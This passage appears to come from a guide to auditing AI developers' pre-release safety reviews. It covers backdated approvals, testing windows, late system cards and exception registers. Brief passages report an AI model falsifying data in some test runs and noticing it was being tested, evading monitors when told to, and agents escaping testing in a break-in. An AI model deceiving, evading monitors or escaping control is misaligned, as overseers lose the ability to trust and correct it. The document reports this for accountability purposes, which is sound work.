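The simplest way to hide a late approval is to type an earlier date on the form. Suppose the executive who approved the March launch on 12 March had written 9 March. The approval lag would then be 10 − 9 = 1 day, and the launch would pass that test. But the approval system would still have stamped the form with 12 March, when the executive saved it. The auditor can calculate a recording lag by subtracting the date on the document from the system's time stamp, which here gives 12 − 9 = 3 days. An executive might have an honest reason for this lag, such as signing on paper while travelling, but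 the signed paper should then exist.

Someone might save a blank approval before the launch and fill it in afterwards, or replace the text of an old approval. The version history should reveal both. If the history is missing, the contents may still show that the date is wrong, for example if an approval dated 9 March quotes a test result from 11 March. The auditor should also ask about serial numbers that don't follow date order, such as a form 411 dated 11 March and a form 412 dated 9 March.

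An approval also serves as the release engineer's instruction to open access. If the engineer opened access on 10 March but received no approval until 12 March, the auditor should ask what the engineer relied on.

People may also leave the approval date unchanged and record a later release date, by describing the first week of customer access as a technical test. An auditor can catch this in the request log by treating the first access by anyone in the new group as the release, whatever it was called.

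Whitehouse (2016) reported a PCAOB warning to audit firms that improperly changing audit files in connection with an inspection breaks its rules and can bring severe penalties. Approval records could be altered too, so an auditor of launches should copy them before telling the executives which launches are under examination.

### Evidence from backdated stock options

The best evidence on how often executives falsify dates, and on what stops them, comes from the stock options they receive as pay. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant, so a lower price on that day makes the option worth more. A company that chooses the grant date afterwards can pick a day when the shares were cheap.

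*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 awards to American chief executives between 1992 and 2002. In the 30 trading days before the 1,668 awards that Lie could classify as unscheduled, the companies' shares did about 3% worse than a standard market model predicted. Over the next 30 trading days, they did almost 4% better than predicted. The pattern was much weaker for awards made at the same time each year, when companies had less freedom to choose the date.

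Lie also found that the part of the returns that followed the general market was unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. Executives could have produced the overall pattern without false dates by asking for options when they expected good news about their company, but they could hardly have predicted the whole market. Lie concluded that companies had set at least some of the dates retroactively. He cautioned that his method detects the practice across many companies and might be useless for identifying which ones did it.

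A change in the law then allowed a better test. Executives had often been able to wait until after the end of the financial year to report their options, but from 29 August 2002 the SEC required them to report within two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, collected 3,735 unscheduled grants to chief executives made after the change. They compared those at large companies with earlier grants and found that the average abnormal return on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%. They estimate that about 80% of the whole price pattern disappeared.

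The remaining pattern depended on how quickly the executives filed. There was no significant pattern when they filed within one day. When they filed more than three trading days after the grant, the shares did 3.1% worse than predicted in the 30 days before the grant and 7.3% better in the 30 days after it. Executives filed about a fifth of the grants after the legal deadline.

Heron and Lie acknowledge that the scandals at Enron and WorldCom may also have made executives more careful around 2002, but that would not explain why the pattern varied with the speed of filing. Companies that file promptly may be more honest, which could account for that variation but not for the sharp drop after the rule changed. Together, the two comparisons make a strong case that false dates caused most of the pattern.

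According to an SEC complaint that Heron and Lie describe, the person who ran the option plan at the software company Peregrine Systems looked back over the months between board meetings and declared the day with the lowest share price the grant date.

In a larger follow-up, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common such manipulation was. They examined 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies, dated between 1996 and 2005, and compared each company's share return in the 20 trading days after the grant with its return in the 20 days before. If the dates are honest, the later return should be lower about half the time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the grants are manipulated and that the later return is always higher for these. Only half of the remaining grants will then show a lower later return, so the fraction that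 does is

*q* = (1 − *p*) / 2, which gives *p* = 1 − 2*q*.

In their data, the later return was lower for about 43% of grants, so *p* is roughly 1 − 2 × 0.43 = 14% (their unrounded figure is 13.6%). The rate was higher for unscheduled grants priced at the market price on the stated date, which are the most profitable to manipulate.

| Group of grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Unscheduled, at market price, before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
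| Unscheduled, at market price, after the rule | 10.0% |
| The same after the rule, filed on time | 7.0% |
| The same after the rule, filed late | 19.9% |
| All grants filed within one day | 0.3% |

These estimates also include other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. The 0.3% figure suggests that those tricks contributed little, because an executive could still use them while filing immediately.

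An AI developer could adapt the two-day rule by having its approval system send every approval to internal audit within a day. Auditors should then examine late entries most closely. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC's rule had legal force and made the filings public, and many executives still missed the deadline. Lie also noted that option plans did not specifically forbid a grant date earlier than the decision. A developer's rules should therefore state that an approval takes effect only when the system records it.

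The statistical method is of little use for launches, because they have no share price that could reveal a false date. Sixty launches would also be too few, since chance alone would typically move an estimate of this kind by about 13 percentage points even if every date were genuine. An auditor inside the company can use a better method, which is to check the records of each launch.

### False alarms

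Time zones can make a valid approval look late. Suppose an executive in Tokyo approves a launch at 08:00 on 10 September, and an engineer in San Francisco opens access at 18:00 on 9 September. The local dates give an approval lag of −1 day. In universal time, the approval came at 23:00 on 9 September and the release at 01:00 on 10 September, so the approval came two hours before the release. Comparing local dates can also hide a late approval when the executive is in San Francisco and the engineer is in Tokyo. The auditor should convert every time stamp to universal time before calculating the lag.

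Moving approval records to new software can also produce false flags. If the new system stamps every old approval with the transfer date, all earlier launches will seem to have been approved late. Many identical time stamps are a sign of this, and the old system's backup should contain the real ones.

A staged release can appear to precede its approval if the auditor pairs the wrong dates. Suppose a company approves a preview on 30 September and opens it on 1 October, then approves general release on 19 October and opens that the next day. Each launch followed its approval, but a spreadsheet with one row per model might compare the first access with the last approval and show a lag of −18 days. Giving each stage its own row avoids this error, and is appropriate because each stage gives a new group of people access. If the preview had no approval of its own, the negative lag correctly shows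 that access came before approval.

Minor updates are harder to judge, because an earlier review may legitimately cover them. The European Commission lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause serious harm, or know of any change that would materially increase the danger. Independent outsiders do not need to test such a model.

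An update of this kind will fail the checkpoint match and may have no testing window. The auditor can clear it if a note from before the release names the reference model and gives the scores. The auditor should also check that the reference model still qualifies. If it stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the review.

### Poor reviews with good dates

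A company can satisfy every formula even if its review was poor. Testers may have had the model for a full ten working days but too little computing power to run their tests properly, or only a version that refused dangerous requests, which would hide what the model could do without its safeguards. The European Commission expects testers to have adequate time, staff, computing power, technical support and information, as well as access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

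The auditor can check some of this without repeating the tests. Computing logs can be used to see whether the testers used the full window or ran everything on the last afternoon. The Code also requires a Model Report to include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A specialist who reads them may notice that the model was failing because of a software fault, in which case a low score is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is. The specialist needs to understand the tests, and someone other than the testers should choose the examples.

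## Shortened testing and late safety reports in the public record

Outsiders rarely know more than two of the seven dates an internal auditor collects for a launch. They know when a company announced a model and, usually, when it published the system card, and they can calculate the documentation lag from those two dates. Companies do not publish their approvals, so outsiders cannot calculate the approval lag. They learn how long testers had a model only if a tester, an employee or the company mentions it.

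Publishing a system card late is a separate failing from rushing or skipping tests, though critics often treat the first as a sign of the second. A company can finish its tests before a launch and publish the results weeks later. It can also give testers too little time, or skip a required test, and still publish the card on launch day. The invented developer published every required card on time, so an outsider who compared its public dates would have found none of its three unrecorded bypasses.

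### Eight launches and their system cards

The table counts from the first day customers or the public could use each model. The dates for GPT-4o, Deep Research and Grok 4 are the ones shown on the companies' announcements and cards.

| Model | First release | First system card | Lag in days | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | OpenAI promised a card at launch, when some features were still to come |
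| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | OpenAI said it had tested before the first release; the card came with wider access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The release was experimental, and Google had finished its tests |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No card | GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | None needed |
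| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | First week of February 2026 | With the model | 0 | None needed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | None needed |

Neither of the 2026 launches has a lag, but this is weak evidence that the industry has improved. Both models are OpenAI's, so they don't show whether Google or xAI has improved. Most of the older launches are in the table because somebody complained about them, which makes 2024 and 2025 look worse than a random selection would. OpenAI also published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on time in April 2025, the same week it released GPT-4.1 without one. It treated the launches differently because it didn't count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

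California's SB 53 gives good reason to expect shorter lags, though, because a large developer could now face a civil penalty for a three-week delay.

The lag also depends on which stage of a release it is measured from. OpenAI first offered Deep Research, an agent that investigates questions on the web, only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the card on the day it extended access to cheaper plans, so the lag is zero if measured from that second stage. The first stage is the right starting point, because those subscribers were already using the system.

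OpenAI handled Astra differently, giving it first to a limited set of organisations and planning to open it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the early restriction was meant to give businesses time to deal with vulnerabilities. The card came out at the start of this stage, so the wider public could read it before getting the model.

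Parts of a card can be newer than the date at the top. OpenAI still dates the Astra card 3 September, but its change log records several later edits. On 22 September the company corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with the wrong settings, and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another appendix on a family of always-on agents called dots. Using the card's date for GPT-6 Sol would make its documentation look 19 days older than it is. OpenAI deserves some credit for keeping a public change log, since without one outsiders would need saved copies of the page to trace the edits.

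### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the British lawmakers

Google had promised several times to publish safety reports. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, trace the first promise to a White House meeting in July 2023. There Google agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than the best models of the time, including its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote describe what a report should contain, but none sets a deadline in days.

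The Gemini case is therefore less clear than it would be under California's present law, because Google could argue that a report three weeks after launch still kept the promise. That argument is weak, since a report on a model's risks is most useful to people before they start using the model.

On 2 April 2025, eight days after the model's release, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had carried out its development and assurance evaluations before the release and that the model card was "forthcoming". The six-page card appeared two weeks later. Google promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model was available to everyone.

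By then Google was calling the release a "preview". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, found that people could use the model through two Google products, with some limits. Google also said it was making the model widely available to American college students. This was a launch to a large part of the public, not a small experiment with chosen testers, which might have justified publishing the card late.

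Kevin Bankston, an adviser to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and offered two possible explanations. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have completed the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Either would result in a late card with few results, so the publication date is not enough to determine which is right.

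An auditor inside Google could check the assurance report's version history to see whether Google completed the report before 25 March and was only late to publish, or launched the model without finished tests, which would be much more serious. The public evidence better supports late publication, because Google made a specific statement about its testing, while Bankston inferred from the card's lateness and lack of detail that tests might be missing.

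Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston took this to mean that versions adapted for particular purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity, might not get separate results, even though further training can markedly change a model's behaviour. Under such a policy, outsiders could not calculate a reporting delay for later versions, because those versions would have no report of their own.

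Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on 29 August that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, about the release. The lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and objected that the first card lacked any substantive detail about outside evaluations. Google had apparently already published its longer report in late June, about three months after the first release.

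Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), rigorously check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". In April the company had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked whether AISI had tested the model. It answered in August but gave no dates, so outsiders still could not tell whether AISI had tested the model before or after 25 March.

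The lawmakers asked Google to publish its evaluations on a set timetable and to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would have prevented Google from using a label such as "preview" to postpone the due date. The lawmakers also asked Google to name the government agencies and other outside organisations involved in testing each model, with exact testing timelines. Outsiders could then have calculated the testing window themselves, which they can almost never do at present.

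### How long testers had

Most of what outsiders know about short testing windows comes from unnamed employees and from the testers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In its August system card, OpenAI said that outside red-teamers had been working on earlier versions of the model since early March. The week therefore covered one important set of tests, and testing as a whole took longer.

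In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of that report, these people said that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. Eight accounts are better evidence than one, but outsiders have no log they can use to check the reported testing times.

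OpenAI answered that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, since more computers can finish the same work sooner. It is less convincing for expert red-teaming, because someone trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of an unfamiliar model needs time to learn how it responds and to try again. Efficiency also cannot explain why testing became less thorough, if the eight people were right that it did.

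OpenAI released o3 and its system card on 16 April, five days after the Investing.com summary appeared. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. Comparing release dates with the dates of safety reports would give o3 a perfect score and Gemini 2.5 Pro a poor one, although the complaints about short testing concerned OpenAI.

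The Astra card is more precise about outside testing than these earlier reports. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deception by AI models, had three days with a nearly final version. It could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, on only two of those days. Three days is far short of the European Commission's example of 20 business days. But Apollo was one of several outside testers, and OpenAI ran many tests of its own, so Astra's whole testing period was longer than three days.

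Apollo's work supports part of OpenAI's argument about automation. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on one simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, and Apollo found no falsified data. Human testers could not have supervised that many runs one by one in three days.

But Apollo did not think the low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends. It cited the limited time and the fact that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested, in about 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and running the same test 20,000 more times would not remove that doubt. Testers would need to design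 more realistic situations, which takes time even with fast computers.

Adding computers cannot shorten some tests by much. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A tester with three days would have used 41 of the 72 hours on this one target, and might have run out of time if the first attempt had needed more corrections.

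The AISI also reported that it had limited time to test whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It did not complete its tests of long tasks that use tools, so it was less sure how Astra might evade monitoring in practice. OpenAI published these limitations in the card and released the model anyway. This does not show that OpenAI bypassed its review, because the public record does not establish that its rules required the institute to finish those tests, and an authorised executive may accept incomplete evidence.

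Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government and that the government had asked for no changes. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes this remark but expresses doubt that the officials running the tests understood what they were testing. Brockman's statement establishes that the government did some testing, but without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the testers had enough time.

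### What testers may disclose

Outside testers are not entirely free to complain about short access. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract excerpts it attached treat both the terms of the agreement and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A tester whose contract specified three days of access might therefore need OpenAI's permission to mention that limit.

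OpenAI published Apollo's and the AISI's remarks about time in the Astra card, so it does not suppress all such criticism. Still, a card in which no tester mentions a time limit is only weak evidence that they all had enough time. In the same document, OpenAI sets out principles for access, confidentiality and payment, but no minimum testing period. A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by printing the dates when testers got access and when their results were due beside each outside evaluation.

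In 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outside experts spent several weeks examining how OpenAI had estimated the worst that someone could do with those models after further training. OpenAI changed some of its tests in response, and recorded which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. Testers who get a nearly final model for only three days can report a problem, but they have little chance of getting the company to redesign a test and run it again.

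Public dates sometimes show the maximum time available for testing, even when no tester has spoken. OpenAI disclosed that it had begun training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. According to an inference in the LessWrong commentary, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents running on this model to work on a mathematical problem on 1 September. Any evaluation of the model before that use must have taken place within those four days.

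That is a real limit, but it does not prove that OpenAI skipped a required step. The company may have relied partly on its tests of earlier models, or restricted what the agents could do. Starting 10,000 agents is not in itself a launch if the same few researchers were running them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before wider internal use. If that rule covered the August model, an auditor inside the company would want its test results and would check that they came before 1 September.

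### Missing tests

It is much harder for outsiders to establish that a test was skipped than that a card was late. If a card does not mention a test, the company may have skipped it or may have run it and left out the result. Only an admission by the company, a leaked document or a tester's statement is likely to show which happened.

OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI may well have tested GPT-4.1 fully, since its explanation concerned only publication. An auditor would ask who decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier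 model, and whether that decision also reduced the tests it had to pass.

### The missing risk tiers

A more recent dispute concerns ratings that OpenAI promised to assign. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 set out risk tiers for four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that the company promised to assess each new model in all four and give it a tier from one to three in each. The tier is supposed to determine which mitigations the model needs.

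In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year, citing the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 release in July and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published system cards for all three, but none contained a tier in any category. This complaint was separate from the group's earlier one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI told Forlini it was confident that it complied with the law. It pointed to the *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had evaluated these models, and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

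This is a fair answer for two of the four categories. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, so a reader can roughly guess the corresponding tiers. The answer does not work for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which have no ratings of their own in the Astra card. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, and the only other category it rated in the card was the ability to improve AI systems, where Astra fell below High.

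OpenAI did not ignore the danger of loss of control, and published a lot of evidence about it. It reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It also found that Astra was less likely to break security restrictions. But the main use of a tier is to let readers check which mitigations OpenAI had committed itself to, and without one they cannot do that, even with all this evidence.

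The Midas Project's charge combines two possible failures by OpenAI, not assigning the tiers and not publishing them. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing from the cards, but they can't confirm that OpenAI never assigned them, because it might have recorded them internally or in its reports to European regulators. If OpenAI did assign them before each launch, it may still have been required to publish them under SB 53. The law calls for a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and a tier looks very much like a result. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke a commitment in its own framework, regardless of what it had to publish.

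An internal auditor could quickly tell which of these possibilities is true by asking for each model's record of the four tiers and checking its creation date. If Astra's record was created before 3 September, this would be a dispute about publication, but a record created after the Midas Project's complaint would not be evidence that OpenAI had done the work in time.

OpenAI is open to this charge because it made a precise promise. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would be much harder to catch, so companies have a reason to promise less if California punishes broken promises without requiring a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how much detail to require in these frameworks among the choices the state has to make.

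### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The case centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes on its first page. Its introduction describes experimental models that escaped from testing but does not mention the missing tiers. The suit therefore does not directly respond to the Midas Project's charge and is not proof that the charge was right.

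Parts of the suit are still relevant to pre-release review. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If proven, they would be evidence of poor control over testing, which is a different failing from a short testing window or a late safety report.

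Bonta's office has had trouble getting the records it would need. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the office's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the state's account is accurate, even an investigator with legal powers has so far had to rely largely on public material.

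## Testing the register of exceptions and waivers

An internal auditor can ask a developer for its exception register, whereas California's lawyers may have to work from blog posts and redacted messages. The auditor needs the register to understand the launches flagged by a comparison of dates. A short testing period may have had a good reason, and a proper entry includes that reason, the name of the person who accepted it and a date before the launch.

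The auditor also has to test the register itself, because a company can leave departures out of it, approve them too late or promise safeguards that nobody puts in place.

### What an entry should contain

NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) lists ten items that people must supply when they ask to depart from the agency's rules on mission safety and success. NASA calls this permission "relief", and its staff usually call the document a waiver or a deviation. Most of the items apply to model releases with little change. The last column of the table shows how the invented developer might fill in the entry for its voice update.

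| Register field | What NASA asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement set aside | The requirement and the nature of the departure | The update will skip the biology tests, which cuts the testing window to six working days |
| Reason | Why it is "not possible, or desirable, to comply" | The update changes only the model's speaking voice |
| Risk accepted | The change in risk to the public, staff, property, crew and mission | Very small, because the new training data contain no scientific text |
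| Substitute safeguards | "Alternate actions to be taken for managing the risk" | A one-day check that the model's answers on biology have not changed |
| Reviewers' advice | Findings and recommendations of the project's independent safety official | The biology testers agree, but want full tests on the next version |
| Expiry and closure | "When and whether compliance will be achieved" | Expires on 31 March; closed on 3 March, when the next version passed the tests |
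| Approver and date | Approval, and acceptance of any added risk, before relief takes effect | Head of safety, 12 January; the launch followed on 2 February |

Because the request includes the reviewers' advice, whoever signs it also sees any disagreement. The word "whether" is more of a problem because it allows permanent waivers. A developer that grants one has in effect changed its rule and should say so openly.

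NASA also requires confirmation that the relief does not conflict with federal law or a higher-level rule, since it cannot waive requirements that others have set. Similarly, a developer can excuse a launch from its own unpublished testing rules but not from the transparency report that California requires. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so an exception that the framework does not provide for may violate the law even if an executive signs it.

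When human safety is at stake, NASA wants formal agreement from the people who will bear the risk (or their official spokespersons) and from their supervisors. A developer cannot apply this item because it cannot ask everyone a model might harm. Telling the board is a weak substitute, since the directors bear little of the risk.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is stricter about reasons. It sets minimum safeguards for federal agencies that use AI in important decisions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard only after assessing the particular system and its context. The officer must find in writing either that compliance would, on balance, increase risks to people's safety or rights, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The National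 Archives grants such waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. A missed launch date would be unlikely to meet either standard. These rules govern agencies that use AI, not companies that release it, but a developer could adopt OMB's two grounds almost word for word.

Information-security teams keep similar registers. An entry might cover a server that they cannot update because an old program on it would stop working, and require them to disconnect the server from the internet and replace it by June. Such a register would help an attacker find weaknesses, as would a list of untested models. The company should therefore restrict who can open its register, but let the auditor open it without an executive's permission.

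### Who may approve an exception

At NASA, the person who oversees a requirement decides whether to relax it. For mission assurance rules, this is the chief of safety and mission assurance, who delegates most decisions to the safety official assigned to each programme or project. The chief still decides in a few areas, including nuclear flight safety and the core requirements for spacecraft that carry people.

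Who can waive a rule also depends on the level at which it was set. NASA's *Waiver Process*, an older set of slides, gives the example of a pressure tank. The agency requires a safety factor of N, and the project has added an extra margin, m. The project can drop m by itself, but to go below N it needs approval from a technical authority, a specialist who oversees projects independently of their managers. Similarly, a product team at an AI developer could drop a test it had added itself, but not one that the safety framework requires.

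NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace these posts to the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The board wanted an independent engineering authority to be responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". Some engineers held both a technical authority's post and a management role. On the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work", NASA's *Technical Authority Process* slides barred them from deciding on waivers to requirements set at their own level unless a colleague who did not hold both roles agreed.

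For software, NASA requires signatures from its engineering, information and safety authorities, and also provides for one from its senior information-security official. Its software handbook explains that this prevents any single authority from approving a change while overlooking a critical risk. But each of the four signatories may assume that another has read the request carefully, so an auditor can ask each of them what they checked.

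NASA is now rearranging some of these offices. Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, announced that the associate administrator would also become the agency's chief engineer. The mission directorates would report directly to Isaacman, who argued that this would keep the associate administrator as objective as possible. He also ordered recommendations within 60 days on strengthening the technical authorities while preserving their independence. But he called for "rigorous impatience" in reaching the agency's goals, and an official responsible for both speed and technical caution may find it hard to refuse a waiver. An auditor at an AI developer should find out whether anyone who approves exceptions has a bonus or target that depends on launch dates.

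The auditor should also ask for the requests that approvers refused. If they have never refused one, either staff ask only when they have a strong case or the approval is a formality. Reading a few of the weaker requests will usually show which.

### Checking the register in both directions

The auditor starts with the launches and looks for matching entries. Of the invented developer's 9 flagged launches, 5 have an entry:

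5 / 9 ≈ 56%.

One of the other four was a false alarm caused by time zones. That launch needed no exception, so it should not count against the register:

5 / 8 ≈ 63%.

The remaining three launches are unrecorded bypasses. One is the March launch that an executive approved two days late, and the other two have no approval. The June launch, in which the chief executive overruled the advisory group, also has no entry in the register, but it doesn't need one because the company completed every required step.

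An entry in the register counts as a match only if it covers the version the company released, the step it skipped and the date of the launch. The right model name is not enough and, for example, permission to skip the biology tests does not cover a late approval.

The auditor then traces each entry in the register to its launch. Five of the 6 entries belong to flagged launches. The sixth shortened the testing window for a launch that the company later cancelled. The auditor should check the access log to confirm that nobody outside the testing team used that model. The company should also close the entry, or a product manager may later treat it as permission for the next model.

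This second comparison also tests the auditor's own methods. If an entry records a skipped step at a launch that the date tests had passed, those tests missed a departure and may have missed others. Here they flagged all 5 of the launches with an entry, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the date tests caught only 55% of departures, the chance that they would catch all five would be

0.55⁵ ≈ 5%,

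which is unlikely but possible. In that case, the 8 real departures that they found would point to a total of about 8 / 0.55 ≈ 15. The calculation also assumes that hidden departures are as easy to detect as recorded ones, and they are probably harder. The 63% is therefore the register's coverage of the departures that the auditor knows about, and its coverage of all departures could be lower.

### Why an empty register is a warning

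A manager may present an empty register as proof of discipline. Suppose that each launch has only a 5% chance of needing an exception, and that the launches are independent. The chance that none of 60 launches needs one is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

A developer that launches often but has an empty register has been lucky, has very loose rules or does not write its exceptions down. At a company with three launches a year, an empty register would be only weak evidence of loose rules or unrecorded exceptions.

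US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards in OMB's rules to each "high-impact" use of AI. Otherwise they had to stop using it or obtain a waiver. A use is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Most of the agencies did not mention waivers in their published lists of AI uses. The only waiver the article describes is from the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it probably did not need a waiver.

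The lack of waivers did not mean that the agencies had met every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own list showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the stage before deployment. These decisions may all have been right, since an office assistant often has no significant effect on anyone's rights, but each one removed the need for a waiver.

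An auditor who finds few exceptions at an AI developer should therefore look for launches that somebody reclassified, for example as a minor update, a pilot or a model below the frontier. OMB also exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards, but only if the pilots are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them in a central record. The auditor can ask for the same kind of record for partner tests.

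OMB deals with empty registers by requiring agencies with no active waivers to say so publicly. A developer could ask the head of each product team to sign a similar statement every quarter. People forget to record exceptions, but they are more likely to check for them before signing a statement that there are none.

### Four measures from six entries

The auditor reviews the invented developer's register on 1 December 2026.

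| Entry | Requirement set aside | Exception approved | Launch | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology tests, for an update to the speaking voice | 12 January | 2 February | 3 March |
| 2 | Outside red-teaming, for a small translation model (three-month waiver, renewed twice) | 2 February | 20 February | Open |
| 3 | Repeat tests after a late bug fix | 17 April | 21 April | 30 April |
| 4 | Normal approval before launch, for an emergency fix | 9 July | 8 July | 20 July |
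| 5 | Normal approval before launch, for an "urgent" customer preview | 18 September | 15 September | Open |
| 6 | Full testing window | 9 October | Planned for 14 October, cancelled on 13 October | Open |

An entry's age is the number of days from its approval until somebody closed it, or until the day of the audit if it is still open. The ages, from shortest to longest, are 11, 13, 50, 53, 74 and 302 days.

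| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved after the fact | Entries 4 and 5: 2 / 6 | 33% |
| Share granted in the week before launch | Entries 3 and 6: 2 / 6 | 33% |
| Renewals per waiver | 2 renewals / 1 waiver | 2 |
| Median age | (50 + 53) / 2 | 51.5 days |

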